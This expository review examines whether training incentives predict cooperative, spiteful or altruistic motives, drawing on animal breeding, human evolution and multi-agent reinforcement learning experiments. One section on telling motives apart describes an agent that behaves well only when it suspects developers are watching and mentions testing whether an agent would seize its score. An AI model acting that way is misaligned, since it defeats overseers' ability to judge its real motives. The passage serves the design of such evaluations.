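This is encouraging for the first of Macé and colleagues' conditions, but shapes and colours are much simpler than another agent's welfare. These agents also couldn't reflect on their goals, so the experiment provides little evidence about the second condition. Because Brown and Young trained each agent only once, they couldn't measure how much repeated runs of the same training would differ, which is central to Hubinger's distinction.

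### How tests could tell motives apart

If training leaves an agent's motive uncertain, a developer can try to infer it from behaviour. Watching the agent with the same partners may not be enough to reveal the motive. Suppose a cook keeps blocking the stove. He may want the stove for himself, or he may want to annoy a colleague who needs it. If we pair him with someone who cares only about delivering the food, a cook who wants the stove will keep using it, but a spiteful cook will start blocking the door his new partner needs.

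Villin and Dimitrakakis turned this idea into a method. They assume that agents follow the earlier formula for altruism and spite and are in a kind of equilibrium that allows for random mistakes. They prove that, under these assumptions, an observer can work out the weights exactly if each agent appears in two groups that behave differently enough. In simulations with three players at a time, their best method had an error of 0.024 when it used observations of several groups and 0.352 when it used only one. Random guessing would have an error of 1.

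They also simulated a kitchen with slightly spiteful cooks, inferred what each one wanted, and used the results to build AI partners with any chosen degree of altruism. With their method, the more altruistic partners helped the cooks. An older method didn't separate what the cooks wanted for themselves from how they felt about others. When the researchers made partners built with that method more altruistic, the cooks they worked with didn't benefit, and some did worse.

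The method assumes that an agent's concern for others is the same whoever they are, and that agents know what others want. Of the five motives in the table, only caring about the partner fits these assumptions well. An agent that gives because it fears punishment would look altruistic among partners who can punish it, so the method could overestimate how well the agent would treat a partner who can't.

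A developer can look for such differences by changing one feature of a situation at a time. If an agent gives in public but not in private, it probably cares about its reputation or about punishment. If it gives to strong partners but not to weak ones, even in public, punishment is the better explanation. The developer should also vary the stakes because, as we saw, agents with slightly positive and slightly negative weights behave identically when helping and harming require the agent to give up a lot.

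Spite needs a different test, because a useful agent may sometimes have to punish others. Macé and colleagues consider it an open problem to distinguish justified punishment from spite. One possible test lets the agent give up 1 point to make a past wrongdoer lose 6, when the two will never meet again and nobody else will find out. Punishment then can't deter anyone, so an agent that still punishes probably wants revenge or is following a rule too rigidly.

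These tests work less well if the agent recognises them. An agent that wants to be deployed has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects that developers are watching, so a private meeting is informative only if the agent believes it is private. Fear of punishment and wanting the score are the hardest motives to separate, because they lead to the same behaviour in every column of the table except the last. A developer can't safely offer an agent a real chance to seize its score, and a simulated chance is a good test only if the agent believes it is real.

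## What do selective breeding and human evolution show?

Breeders are in much the same position as AI developers. They decide which animals reproduce by counting results such as eggs and surviving birds, and they don't choose the motives behind those results. The main difference is that a hen doesn't know she is being tested, so she can't behave well just to pass.

### Choosing the best hen or the best cage

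Hens that live together sometimes peck at each other's feathers, which can lead to cannibalism. Farmers often trim hens' beaks to limit the damage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an attempt to solve the problem by breeding. Starting in 1982, Muir housed White Leghorn hens in shared cages, putting daughters of the same father together. He then kept or rejected each family as a whole, according to how well its hens survived and laid.

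In the second generation, 68 percent of the hens died within a year. By the sixth, 8.8 percent did, and most of that drop had happened by the third. Eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of this gain came from hens living longer, since the average hen survived about twice as many days but laid only about 30 percent more often while alive.

Muir also kept a line of unselected hens, one to a cage, and 9.1 percent of them died in the sixth generation. The selected hens therefore survived about as well in shared cages as unselected hens did alone. But this comparison doesn't show how many unselected hens would have died in shared cages that year. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, compared the birds more directly by housing selected, unselected and commercial hens in cages of twelve. The selected hens fought less than the unselected ones,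 and the commercial hens fought most.

A simple example shows why choosing the best individual layers can have the opposite effect. Suppose a cage holds nine hens. A hen that pecks gains 10 eggs a year, because she gets more of the food, and each of her eight cage-mates loses 5. What happens next depends on what the breeder compares:

- **The best layer in each cage:** a pecker lays 15 more eggs than a cage-mate that doesn't peck, so the breeder picks peckers wherever there are any.
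- **The best layers in the whole flock:** if hens are caged at random, a pecker lays 10 more eggs than other hens on average, so pecking still spreads.
- **The best cages:** each pecker adds 10 eggs to her cage's total and removes 40, so the breeder rejects cages with many peckers.

Once every hen pecks, each gains 10 eggs and loses 40, so the flock lays less even though the breeder always chose the best layers. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) report a similar result in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*. When breeders selected hens individually, egg production fell and more hens died from pecking and cannibalism.

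Housing relatives together changes the second case, because a pecker is then more likely to have cage-mates that peck her. Her average advantage over other hens in the flock falls to 10 − 40*r*, where *r* is the relatedness within a cage. This is zero for half-sisters and negative for full sisters. But relatedness doesn't help a breeder who picks the best layer in each cage, because a pecker still beats her cage-mates by 15.

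Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, made similar calculations using effects measured in real flocks. The table gives the predicted change in days of survival after one generation of equally strong selection.

| Breeder chooses | Unrelated cage-mates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individuals, crossbred hens | −8.1 | 0.0 | +8.1 |
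| Best cages, crossbred hens | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |
| Best individuals, purebred hens | +9.7 | +12.6 | +15.5 |
| Best cages, purebred hens | +9.6 | +16.1 | +22.1 |

In the crossbred flocks, hens with genes for a long life tended to shorten the lives of their cage-mates, so breeding from the longest-lived hens would have made survival worse when cage-mates were unrelated. The purebred hens didn't show this pattern under the same scoring rule and housing, and selecting individual hens would have worked about as well as selecting whole cages when cage-mates were unrelated.

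Ellen and colleagues found no systematic pattern across species either. Among mink, the animals that bite more also get bitten more, so breeding from mink with few bite marks should also reduce biting. A breeder therefore has to measure how the animals affect each other before predicting whether a scoring rule will favour harm. A developer would presumably have to do the same with agents.

### How well the forecasts worked

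Muir and colleagues tested the theory on Japanese quail, which they kept in cages of 16 and bred for weight at 43 days. They ranked birds by the same formula in two lines, but housed half-siblings together in one and mixed families in the other. A bird that died before weighing counted as zero. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of breeding in the line housed with relatives and by 0.13 grams in the mixed line, and mortality was 6.6 and 8.5 percent, respectively. These gains didn't differ significantly from what the theory predicted. This is good evidence that how animals are grouped can matter a great deal, even when the ranking formula stays the same.

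In an earlier experiment on the same quail population, selecting birds only for their genes' effects on their own growth did not increase their weight, according to *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*. Deaths also rose by about a third of a bird with each successive hatch. Weight did increase when breeders also selected for the genes' effects on cage-mates.

Forecasts were less reliable under commercial conditions. Ellen and colleagues describe an experiment in which breeders selected individually housed hens based on how long their caged relatives survived. In the three generations where breeders also selected a short-lived line, the long-lived line survived 26 to 29 days longer. Compared with an unselected control, however, it survived 13 days longer in one generation, 12 days less in another, and 19 days longer in a third. Deaths from cannibalism depend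 heavily on crowding, light and climate, which can easily hide a modest effect of breeding.

### What the animals learned to want

The selected hens lived together more peacefully, but they were no less aggressive than unselected hens when Craig and Muir put birds together in pairs to compete. In these contests, selected males were more aggressive than unselected males and tended to dominate them. Someone who had seen the birds only in shared cages might have wrongly predicted that they would be gentle everywhere.

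A pig experiment that Ellen and colleagues review had a similar result. Breeders selected pigs for their genetic effect on their pen-mates' growth. After one generation, pigs from the line with better effects bit their pen-mates' ears less and damaged fewer tails than those from the other line, although both lines grew equally fast. Pigs from the better line also fought less when reunited with pen-mates after a day apart, but fought just as much when they first met strangers. The researchers suspected that these pigs were less sensitive to stress rather than less aggressive. If so, a calm temperament was the proxy, and it reduced harm only in some situations.

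The best-known breeding experiment on behaviour, started by the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Siberian fur farms, selected directly for friendliness. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, only foxes that whined, wagged their tails or otherwise behaved affectionately toward a human experimenter could breed, about 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females in each generation. The foxes became much tamer. The breeders scored only what a fox did in front of a person, and a fox might approach because it liked people or because it wasn't afraid of them. *Being a Dog*, a review of domestication, reports that the tame foxes had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, so reduced fear probably explains at least part of their tameness.

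The tame foxes also developed features common among domestic animals, known as the domestication syndrome. The features usually listed include floppy ears, curled tails, shorter snouts and breeding outside the normal season. The breeders did not select for any of these, so the foxes became a famous example of selection on behaviour changing many other traits.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the foxes' ancestors to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had already been breeding foxes in captivity for decades. Co-author Elinor Karlsson told Science News, in *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, that the traits said to accompany tameness already existed in the population and didn't arise within ten generations. Lyudmila Trut, who had worked on the experiment from its start,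 disagreed, saying that fewer than 10 percent of the fur-farm foxes had shown little fear or aggression. A published reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepted some points about the foxes' origins but called Lord and colleagues' test for domestication traits too restrictive.

The critics accept that Belyaev bred tamer foxes but dispute the explanation for side effects such as floppy ears. This dispute matters for forecasting because selection works on whatever variation is already present. If floppy ears were already common in the founding stock, they might have spread by chance or been inherited along with tameness, and the same selection on wild foxes might not have produced them. Similarly, a developer who knows only the training score may miss side effects that depend on what the model was like before training.

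### Predicting people from their ancestors' game

Human evolution selected for surviving descendants, and nobody specified what people should want. Imagine an observer who has never met a person but knows that our ancestors lived in small groups with many relatives, met the same people repeatedly, and sometimes fought other groups. The observer would predict people's desires better by asking which proxies for surviving descendants had worked for our ancestors than by assuming that people want as many surviving children as possible. That assumption would be badly wrong about modern life. A man could have dozens of children with little effort by donating sperm, yet very few men try.

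Unlike this observer, real theorists knew how people behave before they built their models, so they explained most broad human tendencies after the fact. We can still give the models some credit if they lead to new predictions, or if someone without that knowledge would have reached the same answer.

Care for kin is the clearest successful prediction. People knew long before Hamilton that parents love their children, but his rule added the testable prediction that willingness to help should fall as relatedness falls. The observer would also expect people to recognise relatives by imperfect cues, such as growing up in the same home. If so, people who adopt a baby should often love it as their own, and they often do.

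The observer would also predict reciprocity, including gratitude toward helpers and concern for reputation. Trivers explained reciprocity in evolutionary terms after the fact, but his theory also predicts how willingness to help should change with the chance of meeting again. It is less obvious why people help strangers they don't expect to see again. They may do so because our ancestors couldn't always tell which meetings were one-offs. In the repeated donation game with a 90 percent chance of another round, a player who cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner earns 20 points on average, while one who never helps earns 3. In a one-off meeting, a player who helps loses 1 point. If players can't tell the two situations apart, helping earns more on average as long as more than one meeting in eighteen starts a relationship. So the observer could have predicted some kindness to strangers, but only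 by knowing how often our ancestors failed to tell the two apart.

Hostility to outsiders is harder to predict. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated groups whose members could be altruistic or selfish toward each other and hostile or tolerant toward outsiders. Neither altruism nor hostility did well alone, but the two could spread together because groups of hostile altruists won wars. The simulated populations tended to settle either into this warlike state or into a peaceful one where people were selfish and tolerant. Someone using this model could have predicted these two outcomes for humans, but not which one would occur.

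Choi and Bowles built their model to explain traits they already knew people had. Critics question whether ancestral wars were frequent and deadly enough for the mechanism to work. Macé and colleagues mention other proposed explanations, including that groups competed for mates and that harming less closely related people benefits one's relatives.

The observer could have predicted some desire for revenge, because it deters others, but probably not the revenge people take on partners they will never meet again. Threats can stay too harsh when nobody tests them, but our ancestors surely tested each other's threats, and long feuds would have been harmful. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Joshua Jackson and colleagues, which found that people don't consciously consider deterrence when they decide how to take revenge. A desire for revenge could still deter attackers without the avenger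 thinking about it, so this finding alone doesn't count against the deterrence explanation. But researchers explained revenge that deters nobody only after they had seen it. Macé and colleagues also point out that many religions have taught that sinners suffer forever, and they doubt anyone could have predicted this from evolutionary pressures.

The observer would have had the least evidence for predicting whether humans would care about distant strangers and animals. Our ancestors rarely gained anything by helping people on another continent, and most animals can't repay a favour or spread a reputation. The observer would probably have predicted indifference. That fits how most people treat farm animals fairly well, but it doesn't fit people who give money anonymously to foreigners or stop eating meat. We can explain such people afterwards by saying that pity responds to signs of suffering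 in any person or animal, much as a herring gull feeds a strange chick in its nest, but we could have explained indifference just as easily.

### Copying success, or learning to care

One participant in an online exchange about human kindness favoured an explanation by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who wrote *The Evolution of the Social Contract* and *The Stag Hunt*. Genes spread locally, so cooperators tend to interact with each other, which favours cooperation. Skyrms argues that something similar happens within a lifetime, because people copy successful neighbours.

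Suppose people live along a road and play the donation game with both next-door neighbours. Everyone on one stretch gives and everyone beyond it keeps. A giver between two givers earns 4 points, and the last giver on the stretch earns 1. The first keeper earns 3, and the keepers further along earn nothing. If everyone copies the most successful person within two doors, the first keeper copies the giver who earned 4, and the stretch of givers grows by one house each round. A selfish person who reasoned about the consequences of each act would never switch, because keeping always earns more against the same neighbours.

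Another participant objected, much like the shard-theory reader who replied to Soares, that evolution shaped human values only indirectly, by producing a learning process through which each person develops values from their experiences. The Skyrms supporter answered that selection and learning can favour cooperation for much the same reason, so the distinction may matter less than it seems.

Both could be right, because they are answering different questions. Skyrms's account explains why cooperation can succeed, but people could cooperate because they care about their neighbours or because they copy whoever is doing well. Those who copy might stop helping as soon as someone selfish looked more successful. To predict which kind of person will develop, we need to know something about the learning process, which is also why Soares doubts that a very different mind would become kind under similar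 pressures. The Skyrms supporter had doubts about AI too, because a powerful AI would have little reason to think of its choices as correlated with ours and wouldn't have grown up among us.

A third participant pointed out that people are far less kind to creatures with less power, and humans might have less power than an advanced AI. The defender of the learning process replied with a rough calculation. If one person in a thousand is kind enough, selecting that person means halving the pool of candidates about ten times, so the human learning process is only ten halvings away from what we want. Someone else guessed that between one person in ten and one in 100 million would be reliably kind to weaker beings, which gives between 3 and 27 halvings. For comparison, the fox breeders halved the pool of males a little more than four times in each generation. However, the calculation assumes that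 we can recognise the kind person. This is harder than spotting a fox that wags its tail, because we can't easily observe how a person would behave with great power over others.

### One species is one trial

Human evolution shows that selection only for leaving descendants can produce creatures who care about others for their own sake, sometimes including strangers who can do nothing in return. It is much weaker evidence about how likely that outcome is.

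If we had picked one social species, knowing nothing about it, and it had turned out to be kind, the usual 95 percent standard would let us rule out only a probability of kindness below 5 percent. But we didn't pick humans that way. We ask about kindness because we already have it and value it, and a species with other values might ask why evolution so reliably produces those. Billions of people don't provide billions of trials either, because they all inherited most of their nature from the same ancestors.

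Having only one case also makes it hard to tell which features of ancestral life mattered for human kindness. Small groups, long childhoods, language, gossip and war all occurred together, and someone trying to re-run human evolution wouldn't know which to include. Biologists studying insect colonies can compare many lineages in which sterile workers arose separately. Muir and colleagues could house one line of quail with relatives and another with strangers while keeping everything else the same. Nobody can make either kind of comparison with our ancestors, so we can't tell how much human kindness depended on conditions that might easily have been different.

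## Do simulated agents behave as their training incentives predict?

Researchers can re-run a simulation hundreds of times, changing one incentive and keeping everything else the same. They also know every payoff exactly and can make a prediction before they start. Forecasts from the training game should therefore be most likely to work in simulations.

### Sharing among relatives

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, evolved simulated robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could either keep *c* points for itself or give its seven group-mates *b* points to split. Each robot had 33 genes that set the connections in a small neural network, which controlled how the robot moved and whether it shared.

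Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by putting clones in the same group. If six of the eight robots in a group are identical and the other two are unrelated to any of the others, the average relatedness between group-mates is about 0.54. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of *c* to *b*, and ran each combination in 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations.

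By Hamilton's rule, sharing should spread when relatedness is greater than *c*/*b*, and it did in every such combination. When relatedness was lower than *c*/*b*, sharing almost disappeared. When the two were equal, selection should favour neither behaviour, and the average level of sharing stayed close to its starting value of one half, although the levels in separate populations drifted far apart.

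This decades-old prediction could have failed here, because theorists usually derive the rule by assuming weak selection and genes that act separately. Among these robots, at least 40% of mutations changed foraging success by more than 25%, and a mutation's effect usually depended on the robot's other genes. However, the value of a shared item didn't depend on how many other robots shared, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where each gift is worth more when others also give.

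Sharing was also easy to discover, because one output of the network controlled it directly. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* reviews an earlier experiment in which robots had to work together to help their group. Each of ten robots could push a small token alone to earn 1 point for itself, or push a large token with others to earn 1 point for every robot in the group. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots pushed the large ones together.

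The robots that shared food couldn't tell clones from strangers and had no memory of how others had treated them. A sharer moved into a group of strangers would presumably keep sharing, but Waibel and colleagues didn't test this. They had shown earlier that evolved genes produce similar behaviour in physical robots, which is a check on the simulated physics but is little evidence of how robots would treat new partners.

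### Hiding food from competitors

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, studied robots that competed for food and could emit blue light that the others could see. At first the robots emitted light at random. Once they had evolved to find the food, they gathered around it, so their light revealed where it was. A robot that attracts competitors gets less food, so the incentives favour staying dark near food. The robots quickly evolved to emit less light there.

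But some robots kept giving the information away, which Mitri and colleagues found somewhat surprising. According to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, after around 500 generations about 60 percent of the robots never emitted light near food, while about 10 percent emitted it there most of the time.

According to the researchers, the incentive to hide weakened as hiding spread. Suppose each competitor lowers a robot's score by 4 points, and emitting light near food attracts a competitor half the time. Staying dark is then worth 2 points. Once most robots stay dark, light is a poor guide to food and the others have less reason to follow it. If light attracts a competitor only one time in a hundred, staying dark is worth just 0.04 points, and mutations can restore the light about as fast as selection removes it. Someone who calculated only the initial incentive would have correctly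 predicted that robots would emit less light near food, but not where the decline would stop.

About a third of the robots also became strongly attracted to light, while another third came to avoid it. A robot can keep its light off near food without representing what other robots believe, although Discover calls this behaviour deception.

### Reciprocity that pays but doesn't evolve

André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated pairs of robots foraging in the same arena. Now and then a robot got stuck and turned from green to blue. It needed 2,000 time steps on average to break free alone, but its partner could free it five times faster by coming close and waiting. Help that always came at once would cut the share of time a robot spent stuck from about half to about a sixth.

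In the first experiment, the researchers paired robots with random strangers in ten runs and with their own clones in another ten. After 500 generations, they measured how readily the best robot from each run freed a stuck partner. They then repeated the measurement with the partner invisible, so that any help was accidental.

| Robots evolved with | Helping rate, partner visible | Helping rate, partner invisible |
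|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.006 | 0.042 |
| Clones | 0.151 | 0.039 |

Robots that evolved with clones typically foraged until they saw a stuck partner, then stopped to free it. Those that evolved with strangers helped less than they would have by chance, so they were avoiding stuck partners, probably because collisions lowered their scores. Both results fit Hamilton's rule. But these results don't show that the helpful robots pursued their partner's welfare, since a robot that approached anything blue would have earned a similar score.

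André and Nolfi then gave the robots a memory of how often their partner had helped them. Paired strangers stayed together throughout each evaluation, so they had plenty of time to repay each other's help. But in ten runs of 2,000 generations, reciprocity never evolved.

The researchers tested whether the problem lay in the networks or the payoffs by rewarding conditional helping directly. This produced robots that helped only helpful partners, so the networks were capable of it. Like tit-for-tat, these reciprocators could spread among selfish robots once they were common enough. When the researchers added about one reciprocator per generation to evolving populations, helping persisted in all 15 runs.

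The difficulty was getting from selfishness to reciprocity. André and Nolfi bred 62 reciprocators while also selecting for similarity to a selfish robot, and even the closest one differed from it at 15 places in the network. Robots partway between the two were bad at helping. Some focused so much on their partner that they neglected to eat, and others collided with it and couldn't get away. Selection doesn't improve clumsy reciprocators until good ones are already common.

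Even when the robots started out always helping, those among strangers lost this behavior through selection before they could evolve to help conditionally.

André had proposed this explanation in an earlier theoretical paper, so the prediction again came before the result. It contradicts the forecast that a game theorist would usually make by looking for equilibria, which include reciprocity. A forecaster who instead checked whether small changes in the robots' current behaviour would raise their score would have predicted that they would stay selfish. The second method seems safer when a behaviour takes many steps to learn, although an agent that starts with more skill may need fewer steps.

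### Selecting a motive

In these robot experiments, selection acted on behaviour. Wang and colleagues instead applied it to an inner reward that agents learned to maximise within their lifetimes, so selection could produce altruism as a motive.

Wang and colleagues predicted from evolutionary theory that altruism wouldn't evolve if each agent had its own inner reward and agents met at random. In Cleanup, the game with the polluted water supply, such agents did no better than agents with no inner reward. In Harvest, where agents can ruin a field by picking apples too fast, they did moderately better, so the prediction was only roughly right.

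Agents in Harvest could also fine one another, losing 1 point to make the target lose 50. Agents with separate inner rewards did this more than agents that shared an inner reward based on recent payoffs. We would expect this, since the researchers selected only the shared inner rewards by the group's total points.

The evolved motives were easy to inspect because each inner reward was a network with only two hidden units. In Cleanup, the best shared inner reward rewarded agents for seeing others receive rewards. In Harvest, the best one had two large components with opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents there needed a more complicated motive to keep others from over-exploiting the apples. Selection for the group's total therefore produced different motives in the two games. The researchers note that designers can't always anticipate the best weighting between an agent's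 own reward and the group's.

Each inner reward already took the other players' rewards as an input, so evolution only had to find the weights and did not have to produce concern for others from nothing. Agents generally did worse, and their training was less stable, when their inner rewards depended on what other players expected to earn instead of what those players had recently earned. This was probably because the agents had to learn good estimates of future rewards before they could respond to the incentive to cooperate.

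### From Pong to a field of apples

In 2017, Ardi Tampuu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train pairs of agents to play Pong, a simple table-tennis video game, under different rewards. When scoring earned a reward and conceding brought a penalty, the agents learned to score against each other. When both received a penalty whenever the ball left play, they learned to keep it in play. As the rewards moved from the first scheme towards the second, the agents' behaviour shifted from competitive to cooperative. Anyone who knew the rewards could have predicted this behaviour, and the agents didn't need feelings about one another to learn it.

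Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied a harmful action that earned no direct reward. In their game Gathering, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarce. We would again expect the direction of this effect from the payoffs, because removing a rival leaves more apples for the shooter, which matters more when there are few.

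But the agents' abilities also mattered. Those with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, a game where agents earn more by hunting together. A developer who knew only that an agent had become more capable could not have predicted whether it would help or harm others more, because the training game determined which skill was worth learning.

Different learning methods can also lead to different outcomes under the same reward. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a version of Harvest that rewarded them only for eating apples. Agents trained with deep Q-learning, which repeatedly reuses stored experiences, first stripped the field and later learned to harvest more sustainably. This replicated a 2017 result by Julien Perolat and colleagues. Agents trained with proximal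 policy optimisation (PPO), which relies mainly on recent experience, stripped the field and never recovered, whatever settings the researchers tried.

Caftory and colleagues suspect that PPO gets stuck because, once every agent grabs apples immediately, its recent experience contains few examples of what happens when agents wait. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, since PPO and deep Q-learning differ in other ways and deep Q-learning needed many more steps to settle. A forecast based on the rewards alone would have been the same for both methods.

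Caftory and colleagues got PPO agents to restrain themselves by changing their rewards. They ranked whole episodes by the group's total harvest and trained a reward model to predict those rankings. One version of the model learned to give less reward for eating an apple with no others around it. Agents trained with that version harvested more sustainably, but with the other version, the agents' shares became steadily more unequal. When the researchers also ranked episodes by equality, the agents maintained high equality without losing efficiency. As in the hen cages, the scored outcome improved, but the researchers had to check the effects on other outcomes separately.

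### Altruism written into the reward

No robot's score included another's gain, so their helpfulness came from selection. Many other experiments put concern for others directly into the reward. If the agents in these experiments help, we learn that they were able to learn to do what was rewarded, but not whether selection would favour such concern.

This group includes the agents that Rosseau and colleagues rewarded for the payoffs of genetically similar partners. In a second experiment, the agents had to treat all partners alike, but mostly met others from their own community. They cooperated more when communities were more isolated and when helpers gave up less relative to the benefit they provided, as the researchers had predicted. Some cooperation also appeared when agents cared only about their own payoffs. Keeping always earned more than helping in a single game, and these agents gave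 no weight to the future, so their cooperation presumably came from how they learned.

Rosseau and colleagues also published a forecast, which they had not yet tested, for a richer world in which agents would forage, fight and reproduce. Suppose type A shares 60 percent of its genes with types B and C, which share only 20 percent with each other. When food is short, the researchers expect that B and C might attack each other while A stays on good terms with both. A might then mediate between them, or join one to destroy the other. The forecast therefore leaves open whether A would help or harm the others, even if the reward works as intended.

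*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) compared several ways of writing concern for others into the reward. In its simplest game, Escape Room, there are five agents, and at least three must pull a lever to open a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point, and each agent waiting at the door gains 10 if the door opens. The highest possible total is 17 points, when three agents pull and two leave.

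Pulling only benefits others, so a selfish agent has no reason to do it, and ordinary PPO agents never learned to. When two others are already pulling, an agent that weights each other agent's payoff at more than one twentieth of its own should join them, because it loses 1 point and the two at the door gain 20 in total. But one altruist can't open the door alone, so even altruists could remain stuck if nobody else pulls. Several of the methods that added concern for others still reached the best total or came close.

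In most earlier work of this kind, researchers let each agent read the others' rewards directly. Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents that learned to predict their own rewards, then used the same method to estimate other agents' rewards from what they observed. Soares suspects that human empathy relies on a similar mechanism. In Escape Room and Cleanup, the best of these agents cooperated about as well as agents that saw the true rewards. Developers may therefore be able to build this part of empathy deliberately, but the researchers still had to give the agents a motive to act on it.

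The kind of concern for others built into the reward also affected who benefited. In Cleanup, agents rewarded for the average payoff of the others produced 1,530 apples per episode when they could see the true rewards. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. The two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning, and one of them earned nothing. The average doesn't depend on how the gains are divided, so these agents had little incentive to share the work.

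Other agents were averse to inequality, so their reward fell when they were either behind or ahead of others. One version shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally, and produced about 12 percent fewer apples in total. In the earlier formula, such an agent puts a positive weight on the payoff of anyone behind it and a negative weight on the payoff of anyone ahead.

The negative weight caused serious harm in Harvest, where an agent could again lose 1 point to make another lose 50. An agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fire at whoever is ahead. When inequality-averse agents could see everyone's true rewards, they either nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's total averaged −1,935 points. Earlier researchers had pointed out that aversion to being behind can motivate punishment, but a developer who thought of fairness only as a kind motive could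 easily have missed the risk.

Some failures had nothing to do with the incentives. The inequality-averse agents that had shared well in Cleanup judged others partly by estimating their future earnings. In another version of the game, apples and cleaning were worth the same, but each agent could see only part of the map. The estimates then led agents to react to inequalities that weren't there, and cooperation collapsed. Removing the estimates partly restored cooperation, and adding them to agents that knew the true rewards destroyed it.

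### Rewarding attacks

In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) placed four agents in a world based on the video game Minecraft. Agents had to find food, avoid monsters and complete up to 22 achievements, such as collecting coal or making an iron pickaxe, each worth 1 point the first time. In a competitive version, an agent also gained 1 point for attacking another and lost half a point when another attacked it. Agents in this version completed fewer achievements than agents trained on individual rewards alone.

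Agents in a cooperative version, where all four shared the total reward, also completed fewer achievements, so this result doesn't show that competition makes agents less capable. Ye and colleagues think the shared reward was harder to learn from because it rose whenever any agent did something useful, so an agent couldn't easily tell which of its own actions had helped. A developer who saw only the lower scores might conclude that the agents had become less cooperative, when they had received a worse learning signal.

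Under the competitive rewards, two agents that hit each other once would each gain about 0.45 points, after a small adjustment for lost health. They could repeat this until one was close to death, whereas an achievement earned points only once. These rewards seem to favour meeting and fighting, but the agents kept further apart than in the other versions. Perhaps the risk of an early death outweighed the reward for attacking, or perhaps the agents never learned how to gain from it. Either way, their behaviour would have been hard to predict just from knowing that attacks earned points.

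When attacks weren't possible, agents often helped each other without any incentive to do so. An agent could use a crafting table that another had built, which saved it from gathering the wood. Agents used their own tables less than 10 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if they had chosen at random among the four agents' tables. The builders gained nothing when others used their tables, so this help was a by-product of building tables for themselves, and it might stop once they no longer needed them.

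### Unfamiliar partners

Researchers usually check such results by training new agents with different random numbers. Mohamed and colleagues, for example, chose their settings on a few runs and then trained fresh agents on eight more. This is good evidence that the same training game leads to the same behaviour again, but not of what the agents would do in a different game. The researchers did restrict the agents' view and make apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents, but they trained the agents again under the new conditions.

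A 2020 training method called randomised uncertain social preferences provides a limited test with new partners. It varies how much agents share in each other's rewards from episode to episode, and gives each agent only a noisy indication of who shares with whom. After training on a repeated prisoner's dilemma of about ten rounds, agents cooperated with each other. They also defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This is evidence of reciprocity, because agents that had simply learned to cooperate would have treated both partners alike.

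Whether the players learned to reciprocate depended on how the noise in their information differed between them. When both received the same noisy information, they never learned to reciprocate and ended up always refusing to cooperate. When their information differed but was equally reliable, they cooperated with each other, but often kept cooperating with a partner that never did. They learned strong reciprocity when the reliability also varied independently for each player. The method's developer had suspected that such differences were important, but one would not have guessed this from the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. In Cleanup and Harvest, the noise made no important difference, and randomly sharing rewards was enough to produce cooperation.

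In 2021, DeepMind researchers released a broader set of tests called Melting Pot. Agents train together and then, without further training, interact with partners they have never met. The researchers found that this exposed weaknesses that the agents' performance in training had not. Agents that learned together may rely on habits that their usual partners happen to share, so a high score among themselves is weak evidence of how they will treat others.

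The Cleanup agents would be good candidates for such a test. We could replace three of the five with newcomers who only eat apples. Remaining agents that had learned to care about the others' average payoff should keep cleaning for the newcomers, while agents that had learned to dislike inequality should clean less as the newcomers got ahead. Agents that had only learned to clean whenever the water was dirty would also keep cleaning, so we would need to test them with newcomers who gain nothing from clean water too. If an agent had no use for more apples itself and stopped cleaning for these newcomers, it probably cared about its partners rather than the water.

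## Do language models behave as their training incentives predict?

A simulated robot begins training with no habits of helping or harming anyone, but a language model has many before it is trained on a particular game or task. Before anyone rewards it, it learns to predict a vast amount of human text, in which people share food, swindle customers, forgive debts and take revenge. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. They may then reward it for doing well in a particular game or task.

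Reward may therefore select among characters the model can already play, much as the fox breeders selected from the variation already present on fur farms. If so, a little training could change a model's behavior in many situations, including some where the score had nothing to do with other people. Predicting its behavior would then require knowing which character best explains the rewarded act, as well as how many points the act earned.

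### How models play without training on the game

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures how models behave in a game they have not trained on. Seven copies of a model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every player gets 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common pool, which the researchers multiply by 1.6 and divide equally. When all seven share one pool, each token contributed returns about 0.23 tokens to the contributor and 1.37 to the other players combined. A player who cares only about its own tokens therefore contributes nothing.

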